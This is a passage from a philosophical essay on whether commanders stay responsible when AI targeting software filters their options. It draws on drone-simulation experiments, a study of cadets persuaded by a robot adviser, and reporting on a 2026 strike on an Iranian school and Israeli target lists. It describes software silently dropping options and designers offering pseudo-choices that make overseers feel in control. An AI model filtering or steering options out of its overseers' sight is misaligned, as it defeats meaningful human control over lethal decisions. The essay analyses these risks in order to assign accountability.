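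A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select all six actions, four, two or only one. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment more fully. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. The AI also left available the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study, so participants with two or four options could still make tempting mistakes. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible, so that every participant would have at least one crash to judge.

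After that crash, participants rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). This was the only measure of their own moral responsibility. Faas and colleagues compared the groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the answers from lowest to highest and checks whether the groups' ranks differ by more than chance would explain. They differed strongly (H = 98.87, p < .001), and the number of available actions accounted for about 36 per cent of the variation in the ranks of the 274 participants' answers. Follow-up Dunn tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, showed that people with one action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six (p = .01 for each comparison). The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another.

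The item doesn't mention morality or blame. We say that ice was responsible for a crash without blaming the ice, and some participants may have meant only that they caused the crash. The same doubt applies to their answers about the machine. They held the AI and its developer about equally responsible, from which Faas and colleagues infer that they treated the AI as a moral agent. But "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone" could simply mean that the system caused it. Participants also answered questions about blame and punishment, which might have settled this, but the published results do not include those answers. According to the abstract, judgements about the AI and the developer did not change between groups, yet the tests found a difference for the AI (H = 11.35, p < .01), between the groups with one and six actions.

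Restricting people's choices clearly improved their decisions only when it left one action, which always worked in the first nine flights. Across those flights, people with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how many drones they saved. Shorter lists may help more than this result suggests. In a separate analysis of three flights, Faas and colleagues estimated that people with six actions were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate than people with two on the first and fifth flights, but almost as accurate by the ninth. The AI had also removed the mistakes people were least likely to make, so a filter that removed the tempting ones might have helped more.

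Participants rejected every action in less than 2 per cent of decisions. Faas and colleagues count 22 such decisions in the group with one action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six. These add up to 50 of the 2,740 decisions made by the 274 people they analysed, although their discussion gives 44 out of 2,800, which is also below 2 per cent. They suggest that refusing was a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone. A commander's refusal button is different, since refusing strike A would at least spare the civilians whom A would kill.

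### A crash that nobody could prevent

No participant could have prevented the final crash. If people felt responsible only for what they could have prevented, and participants knew they couldn't have prevented this crash, none of them should have felt responsible for it. Faas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants who had a choice did feel responsible. Their situation resembles the hidden backup case, where the commander can withhold approval but the strike will happen anyway.

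A defender of PAP can explain this result as well as a defender of Frankfurt can, although it seems to favour Frankfurt. In nine earlier flights one action had always worked, so people with several actions had good reason to think that another would have worked this time. Their answers about perceived causality support this explanation. Faas and colleagues measured it with three statements, including "I could have avoided crashing the drone" and "I could have prevented the drone from crashing". The groups differed on this measure too (H = 58.58, p < .001), and people without a real choice saw a weaker link between what they did and the crash. Participants may therefore have been applying something very like PAP to a false belief about their alternatives.

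A further experiment could separate the two explanations by telling some participants, after the crash, that no action could have saved the drone. If they still felt responsible, it would suggest that people don't need a real alternative to accept responsibility for an outcome. If their ratings fell to the level of the group with one action, it would suggest that their sense of responsibility had depended on believing they had an alternative. The same question, whether they would still feel responsible, arises for a commander who learns after a strike that a backup would have launched it anyway.

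The groups also had different experiences before the final flight. People with one action had seen it succeed every time they used it, so the crash looked like the AI's first failure. Many of the others had already crashed drones through their own mistakes and had reason to suspect they had made another. When asked about "the crash of the drone", some may have had an earlier crash in mind. Their higher ratings may partly reflect the nine earlier flights, in which their decisions could go wrong, rather than the choice they had in the tenth.

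How a restriction feels may also be a poor guide to how much it matters. Faas and colleagues found that people with only one action felt less autonomous than everyone else, and that the gap grew during the roughly 40-minute experiment. But two actions were enough to restore the feeling, and four or six did not significantly increase it. They warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices that make no practical difference. Targeting software could list A beside two strikes that no competent officer would order. If commanders react as the participants did, they would feel that the choice was theirs, and would feel it just as strongly whether or not the software had dropped D.

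Faas and colleagues argue that if an AI left one suitable and one unsuitable action, oversight would be ineffective and it would be unreasonable to hold the overseer responsible. Taken literally, this describes their own participants who had two actions, and those participants felt as responsible as people who had six. The standard seems too strict, because a person who can tell a good option from a tempting bad one, and has time to do so, can be to blame for choosing the bad one. The argument is more plausible when the bad option is so obviously bad that nobody would consider it, because the list then offers hardly more choice than a single option.

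In the three groups with restricted options, the greyed-out actions stayed on the screen, so participants could see what the AI had ruled out. The commander does not know that D exists and may not feel restricted when shown three strikes. The experiment gives no reason to expect that a hidden filter would make the commander feel less responsible.

The participants were paid volunteers, probably with little experience of drones, and a crash harmed nobody. Faas and colleagues suspect that expert drone pilots would mind losing options more than expert overseers, who may be used to intervening rarely. Military training might make officers feel more responsible for an order than the volunteers did, or more willing to pass responsibility up the chain of command. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experiment, so the findings of all three papers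 rest on one sample.

### Cadets who took a robot's advice

Software can change a choice without hiding any options. Faas and colleagues cite *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) as evidence that AI already heavily influences people's decisions in morally challenging situations. In another study, military participants changed their minds about how many civilians to sacrifice when an adviser suggested it.

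*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 62 American military cadets with an average age of 19. For three months the cadets trained in a simulated command centre with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The adviser was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Each cadet then considered an imaginary war with five options. These ranged from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (6 million deaths) to the reverse (4 million deaths), with three compromises in between.

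Each cadet answered three times. After the first answer, an adviser, either a robot or a human, recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 20 of its 41 cadets and the human 10 of 21. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. About two thirds of the cadets ended with the answer they had first given, 19 had moved towards protecting civilians, and one had moved the other way.

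The cadets who changed their minds usually explained their answers by citing the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers to bear the risks. Most did not say they had simply obeyed. Some said they distrusted the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet the robot changed the minds of about the same proportion of cadets as the human did. With only 21 cadets in the human group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

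This instability makes it harder to test whether a filter was idle by giving the commander similar decisions with complete lists. If commanders are like these cadets, the result could depend on what an adviser, or the software's own recommendation, had just emphasised. It is also unclear which of a cadet's three answers best shows how that cadet weighs soldiers against civilians, since the first came before any advice and the last came after the cadet had heard both sides. Similarly, if the software marked A as its top recommendation, it is unclear how well a commander's approval of A shows how that commander weighs them.

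The design leaves some doubt about how much of the change came from the advice. Every cadet heard the advice to minimise total deaths first, and no group answered three times without advice, so being asked again may have changed some cadets' answers. Tossell and colleagues also measured what the cadets chose, not how responsible they felt, and no lives depended on the answers.

Advice can mislead people about facts as well as values. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) describes two experiments with simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants judged whether an ambiguous image showed enemies or civilians, received an AI agent's opinion, and could change their minds before deciding whether to fire. The opinion was random, but participants did not know this when they deferred to it. The experimenters reminded participants that mistakes could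 kill children so that they would take the task seriously, but did not intend the task to model how militaries identify targets.

Devitt (2022), writing on military teams of people and AI, expects some operators to become detached from their decisions and others to feel overly responsible for what a complex system did. In her account, blame requires that operators understand the situation, are able to intervene, and decide freely. If others have only partly informed them, they are not to blame for what they did not know unless they prevented themselves from finding out. Under these conditions, a commander could feel guilty about D without being to blame.

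### Do ordinary people blame Jones?

Philosophers who discuss Frankfurt cases often say that Jones is obviously responsible. In *Frankfurt and the folk* (2011), Miller and Feltz tested whether people outside philosophy agree. Participants in two studies read stories about people who lacked the alternatives that two popular principles require for responsibility. They still judged these people morally responsible, blameworthy and at fault, both for their bad actions and for the consequences. These results count against many philosophers' assumption that PAP is common sense.

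How much this helps Frankfurt depends on the form of his argument. *Frankfurt-Style Cases User Manual* (Cova 2014) distinguishes a direct argument from an indirect one, in which Frankfurt compares Jones with a normal case where Black is absent. Levy thinks an idle intervener may sometimes affect responsibility, and Cova retells his example. Jillian, a good swimmer with a pathological fear of deep water, sees a child drowning and does nothing. She doesn't know that panic would have stopped her if she had tried to help. In one version, she also doesn't know that a neurosurgeon has implanted a chip that would have calmed her. Levy thinks she is responsible for the child's death only in the version with the chip, although the chip never does anything. If an idle intervener can make someone responsible, perhaps Black can make Jones less responsible.

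Cova replies that the chip may change what Jillian fails to do without changing her abilities. Without the chip, she fails only to try, because trying would have been useless, but with it she also fails to save the child. He compares the chip to a potion in her pocket that would suppress the phobia, which gives her a way to save the child even though she lacks the ability until she drinks it. He adds that even if Levy's doubt is justified, it does not affect the direct argument, because someone who judges that Jones is to blame, with Black already in the story, has not relied on a comparison with the normal case.

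Survey results are most relevant to this direct judgement, but they do not explain it. A participant who blames Jones might think that alternatives are irrelevant, or might blame him, as defenders of the flicker do, for acting on his own when he could have avoided doing so. Participants may also doubt the story. *Forget the Folk*, a review of research on lay views of free will, mentions the problems of long, complicated stories and of participants misunderstanding whether an outcome is inevitable. Both are serious risks for a story about a brain chip that guarantees a vote without ever switching on.

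Much of the later research has tested judgments about responsibility under determinism instead, with mixed results. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* describes an experiment about an imaginary deterministic universe, Universe A. When researchers asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. Researchers have replicated this difference many times, and a meta-analysis found it robust, but they still disagree about the cause. Some attributed it to the emotions that a vivid crime arouses, but *Forget the Folk* reports a meta-analysis of 30 studies suggesting that emotion may have little effect.

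Lay people may also use "free" differently from philosophers. Vierkant, Deutschländer and colleagues (2019), in *Responsibility Without Freedom?*, report earlier surveys in which people counted actions as free when they were spontaneous. They suggest that common sense may not make freedom a condition of responsibility. If so, people could think that a commander who carefully weighed three possible strikes acted less freely than one who picked on impulse, and still hold the careful commander just as responsible. A survey that asked only whether the choice was free would not show how responsible people think the commander is.

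The surveys about Universe A did not involve software that filters options, so applying them to the commander is a guess. But if the same contrast appears in the commander's case, people asked whether officers can be responsible for choosing from a machine's list may tend to say no, yet still blame a particular officer who chose an option with ten deaths when the screen also offered one with six.

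## What recent operations show about the room to refuse or look further

In the invented case, we know that D existed and how many lives it would have saved. We rarely know this much about real operations, because armed forces keep their target lists secret. Reporters have still learned a good deal about one American strike in 2026, and something about Israeli targeting in Gaza. In each case we can ask whether the people who approved strikes could refuse them or look beyond the list, and whether the facts that counted against a strike reached them.

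### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, but several news outlets have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found American forces likely responsible. Just Security, an online journal on law and security, notes that no other country in the conflict is known to operate Tomahawks.

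Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed. A letter from American senators, published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cites reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gives at least 168 dead in total, so some reports may have confused that total with the number of children.

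The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show both inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American targeting database still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

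The fullest account of what followed is Bloomberg's, published in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. It relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. They said that an analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. In late February the administration demanded an overwhelming assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff entered the site, with its old classification uncorrected, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

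According to the New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then checked the site, and all remained highly confident that it was military. Nobody from the teams that work to reduce civilian harm reviewed it. The Pentagon had cut the team at Central Command, which ran the war, from ten people to one, and planners had also decided not to involve it. Reviews by these teams were not mandatory but had become routine. They include working out strike options with a lower risk to civilians, so a review might have added options to the list as well as checking it. Bloomberg's sources could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

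These officials, who were close to the inquiry, blamed an accumulation of small failures rather than one catastrophic decision. Their account does not identify who approved the strike or what that person saw. The Pentagon declined to comment while the investigation continued. By October its leaders planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, although officials said it had been nearly complete for months. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out, in *Questions for Congress*, what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI in targeting.

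### Which reasons reached the people who approved it

If the reviewers believed the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, they could not weigh the lives of the children inside it. Such ignorance excuses people unless they were at fault for it. So their responsibility depends mainly on whether anything gave them reason to doubt the record.

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) summarises a July CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed alerts that information on Iranian targets needed fresh verification, and that commanders in a hurry set them aside. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Two of CNN's sources said that the commanders acted for the sake of "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike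 on the school.

If that is right, then in Fischer and Ravizza's terms the commanders were receptive to a reason to distrust the list but failed to react to it, like Ann with her concert ticket. The theory would not excuse them, as long as some stronger warning would have moved them. A note that the site might now be a school would presumably have been enough.

CNN's report is hard to reconcile with the high confidence that Bloomberg's sources described. Both may be true of different people, since lawyers and imagery specialists may never have seen alerts that senior commanders dismissed. If hundreds of records carried an alert, it would also have been little help in judging any particular building. That many alerts would still have been a reason to slow the whole operation, but only a very senior officer could have done that, and the order to attack came from the political leadership.

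Removing a single target would have been much easier. Unlike the column in the invented case, the site at Minab could not move. According to CNN's sources, analysts updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. That order makes sense when time is scarce, because an old record of a mobile launcher is almost useless. But it is a poor reason to strike a fixed site without checking, since the site would still have been there the next day. Delay had some drawback, because planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but one building out of more than a thousand is unlikely to have made much difference.

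Looking further would also have worked. Fischer excuses people whose efforts would have been useless, such as the ranger whose fuel had leaked away. But here commercial satellite images showed the walls and the playground, and the school operated openly. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, so perhaps the officials' images were older than reported, or perhaps nobody studied them closely. Either way, a recent image would probably have alerted them.

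In Sartorio's chemical plant, two people had to press their buttons together. At Minab it may have been enough for one person to enter the analyst's remark in the main database or act on the alerts. Nobody who had the chance to do either can argue that the other failure made their own harmless.

United Nations investigators reached a harsher conclusion about the United States as a whole. They found that it had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, that the failure went beyond negligence, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. These findings concern what the law required and do not establish which officers recognised which reasons.

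### How much the software contributed

Officials have said little about AI's role. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has confirmed that American forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to process large volumes of data in the campaign, but he has not named the systems. According to Arab News, the United States has not disclosed whether it used AI in the Minab strike.

The claims connecting Maven to the school come from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson denied that the company was responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government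 was primarily responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more from such tools than the contracts promise.

Beyond this we can only infer. The wrong classification was older than Maven's use in this war, and staff working on paper could have copied it too, but Maven may have made it harder to catch. Officials said that work on target lists, which used to take staff hours, took several minutes. That left less time for somebody to wonder about the playground. A reviewer who thinks the software checks for old data also has less reason to check for it personally. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this kind of gap in their discussion of tracing.

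Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions have already caught some anomalies. If so, the designers could probably have provided such a check earlier, which bears on their responsibility or that of the officials who decided what to order. The lack of an earlier check does not excuse commanders who dismissed the alerts they did have.

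Maven raises the question of filtering more directly. According to War on the Rocks, it runs Anthropic's model Claude and helps generate and prioritise targets. Any system that recommends some targets for the first day leaves others for later or drops them, and the public accounts do not cover what Maven ranked below the school or the rule it used. Nobody outside the military can therefore tell whether the filter was idle or active for the officers who approved the list.

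### Final decisions and approval buttons

According to Arab News, Cooper also said that "humans will always make final decisions" about which targets to strike and when. That is consistent with what is known about Minab, where people approved the target, as far as anyone has reported, and the school was still destroyed. His statement establishes who held formal authority, but not what those people knew or whether they had time to use it.

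Witnesses made this point in September at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. They told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI has helped to make, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

The pace of the war is the usual evidence for such doubts. War on the Rocks calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is right, but it measures the pace of the strikes, and nobody has published how long the reviews took. Planners approved many of the targets in the days before the war, and several officers can work at once. If five officers had shared the work round the clock for three days, each target would have had about 22 minutes. Some reviews could also have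 taken much less than 86 seconds and others much more, so the average doesn't show whether anyone had time to look twice at Minab.

A person with very little time can still refuse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, broke protocol and declined to report the attack as confirmed, because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov's own idea of how a nuclear war would begin gave him a reason, independent of the machine, to distrust it. If the target file described the site simply as a Revolutionary Guard facility, it gave reviewers at Central Command no comparable clue. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," Petrov said later, adding that nobody would have objected if he had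 passed the alarm on.

Petrov's case supports both sides of the argument about buttons. It shows that a refusal option can be real even under extreme pressure, but also that the option guarantees little, since by his own account another officer with the same authority and the same screen might well have sent the report.

### Target lists in Gaza

During the war in Gaza, Israel reportedly used several machine-learning systems to propose targets. Arab News repeats the claim that analysts went from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. The Lavender system caused an uproar after the Israeli magazine +972 reported that it produced very long target lists, which people reportedly gave only a cursory check.

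An officer who makes only a cursory check can still respond to some reasons. If he checked only that each name belonged to a man, he would strike off a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, and that alone meets the weak standard. He would not notice that a man on the list was a teacher who shared a militant's name.

Unlike the invented commander, this officer might be able to open the file and find out, so he is limited by the time he gives to each name and perhaps by his instructions. An officer who looked at the intelligence afresh could recognise many more reasons to reject a name.

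An investigator could not tell from the number of targets which kind of check was usual in Gaza. One officer checking 100 targets in an eight-hour shift would have nearly five minutes for each, and a large staff would have far longer. The investigator would need logs of what officers opened and for how long.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist who studies military technology, told Arab News that humans are still responsible for mistakes when they use AI, but that AI makes it harder for them to feel responsible, which may make them more willing to use force. Her prediction is about officers, and the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues supports it only for people left with a single option.

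### Records that would test a commander

To judge whether the people who approved these strikes were sensitive to reasons, an inquiry would need records that no government has published for Iran or Gaza:

1. Rejection rates: how many recommended targets each reviewer refused, and for what stated reason.
2. Time per decision: how long each reviewer had the file open, and which parts of it.
3. Omissions: which targets or strike options the software removed or ranked too low to display, and the rule it applied.
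4. Warnings: which alerts each person saw, who dismissed them, and whether anyone asked for more information.

By itself, a rejection rate is weak evidence of how carefully an officer reviews targets. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, 20 of which are mistakes. One officer studies the files and refuses those 20. Another refuses 20 at random and catches, on average, only 0.4 mistakes (20 × 0.02). Both refuse 2 per cent. To tell them apart, the military could plant known errors in exercises and count how many each officer catches. An officer who refuses nothing might also be reviewing carefully, if earlier reviewers had already removed every bad target.

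Only the record of omissions could show that a strike such as D was missing. The record of warnings would help most with Minab, because the dispute over blame there depends on who saw the alerts and what they did next.

It is uncertain whether such records exist. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when journalists and others pressed the United States over reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the department said it could not determine whether it had used AI. Older methods of review were better: War on the Rocks notes that after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed.

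Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that AI systems can leave a better record than people do, because they can log both the information considered and the options rejected. He distinguishes this record from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the result. A complete log would show that a commander ignored an alert, but not whether the reason was haste, indifference or a sincere belief that the alert was wrong.

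### The cost of refusing the tool

Filler also objects to concluding from Minab or Gaza that commanders should do without such software. If an AI tool would distinguish soldiers from civilians better than a human staff, a commander who rejects it accepts foreseeable and avoidable deaths. Filler calls this a form of "dirty hands", the philosophical term for the wrong a leader still bears when every option does harm.

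The argument applies to the invented case. Suppose a human staff, working until dusk, would have found only strikes that killed at least ten people, while the software found C, which kills six. A commander who refused on principle to use the software and ordered the staff's best strike would be to blame for at least four deaths. This is true even though the software also failed to display D, because an incomplete list can still be better than any other available.

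But Filler means a tool that is more precise than the alternative and operates under strict constraints. The duty arises only once someone has shown that the tool meets these conditions, which again requires records of its errors. His argument supports using the tool, but not following every recommendation it makes. He thinks that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is morally no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. CNN's sources describe something close to that at Minab, where the missiles were precise but the record was wrong. Filler also grants that a simple, predictable system may be preferable to an advanced one that nobody can understand.

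On Filler's account of when a commander may accept civilian deaths, the missing options matter more than he acknowledges. The commander has to judge that the harm is proportionate to the military objective and that no less harmful means are available. A commander who sees only A, B and C can make the second judgement only about those three. Anyone who accepts Filler's standard should therefore want the software to show which strikes it rejected, or at least to report that none of them would have achieved the same result with fewer deaths.

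He compares the commander to a navy captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another through somebody's negligence. The navy relieves her of command because command is inseparable from responsibility, and because leaders must build organisations that behave well without constant supervision. This is a sound rule for deciding who should keep a command, but it applies even if she recognised no reason to act that night, so relieving her is not the same as blaming her for the collision. The same rule could justify removing a senior commander after Minab even if no alert had reached that officer's screen.
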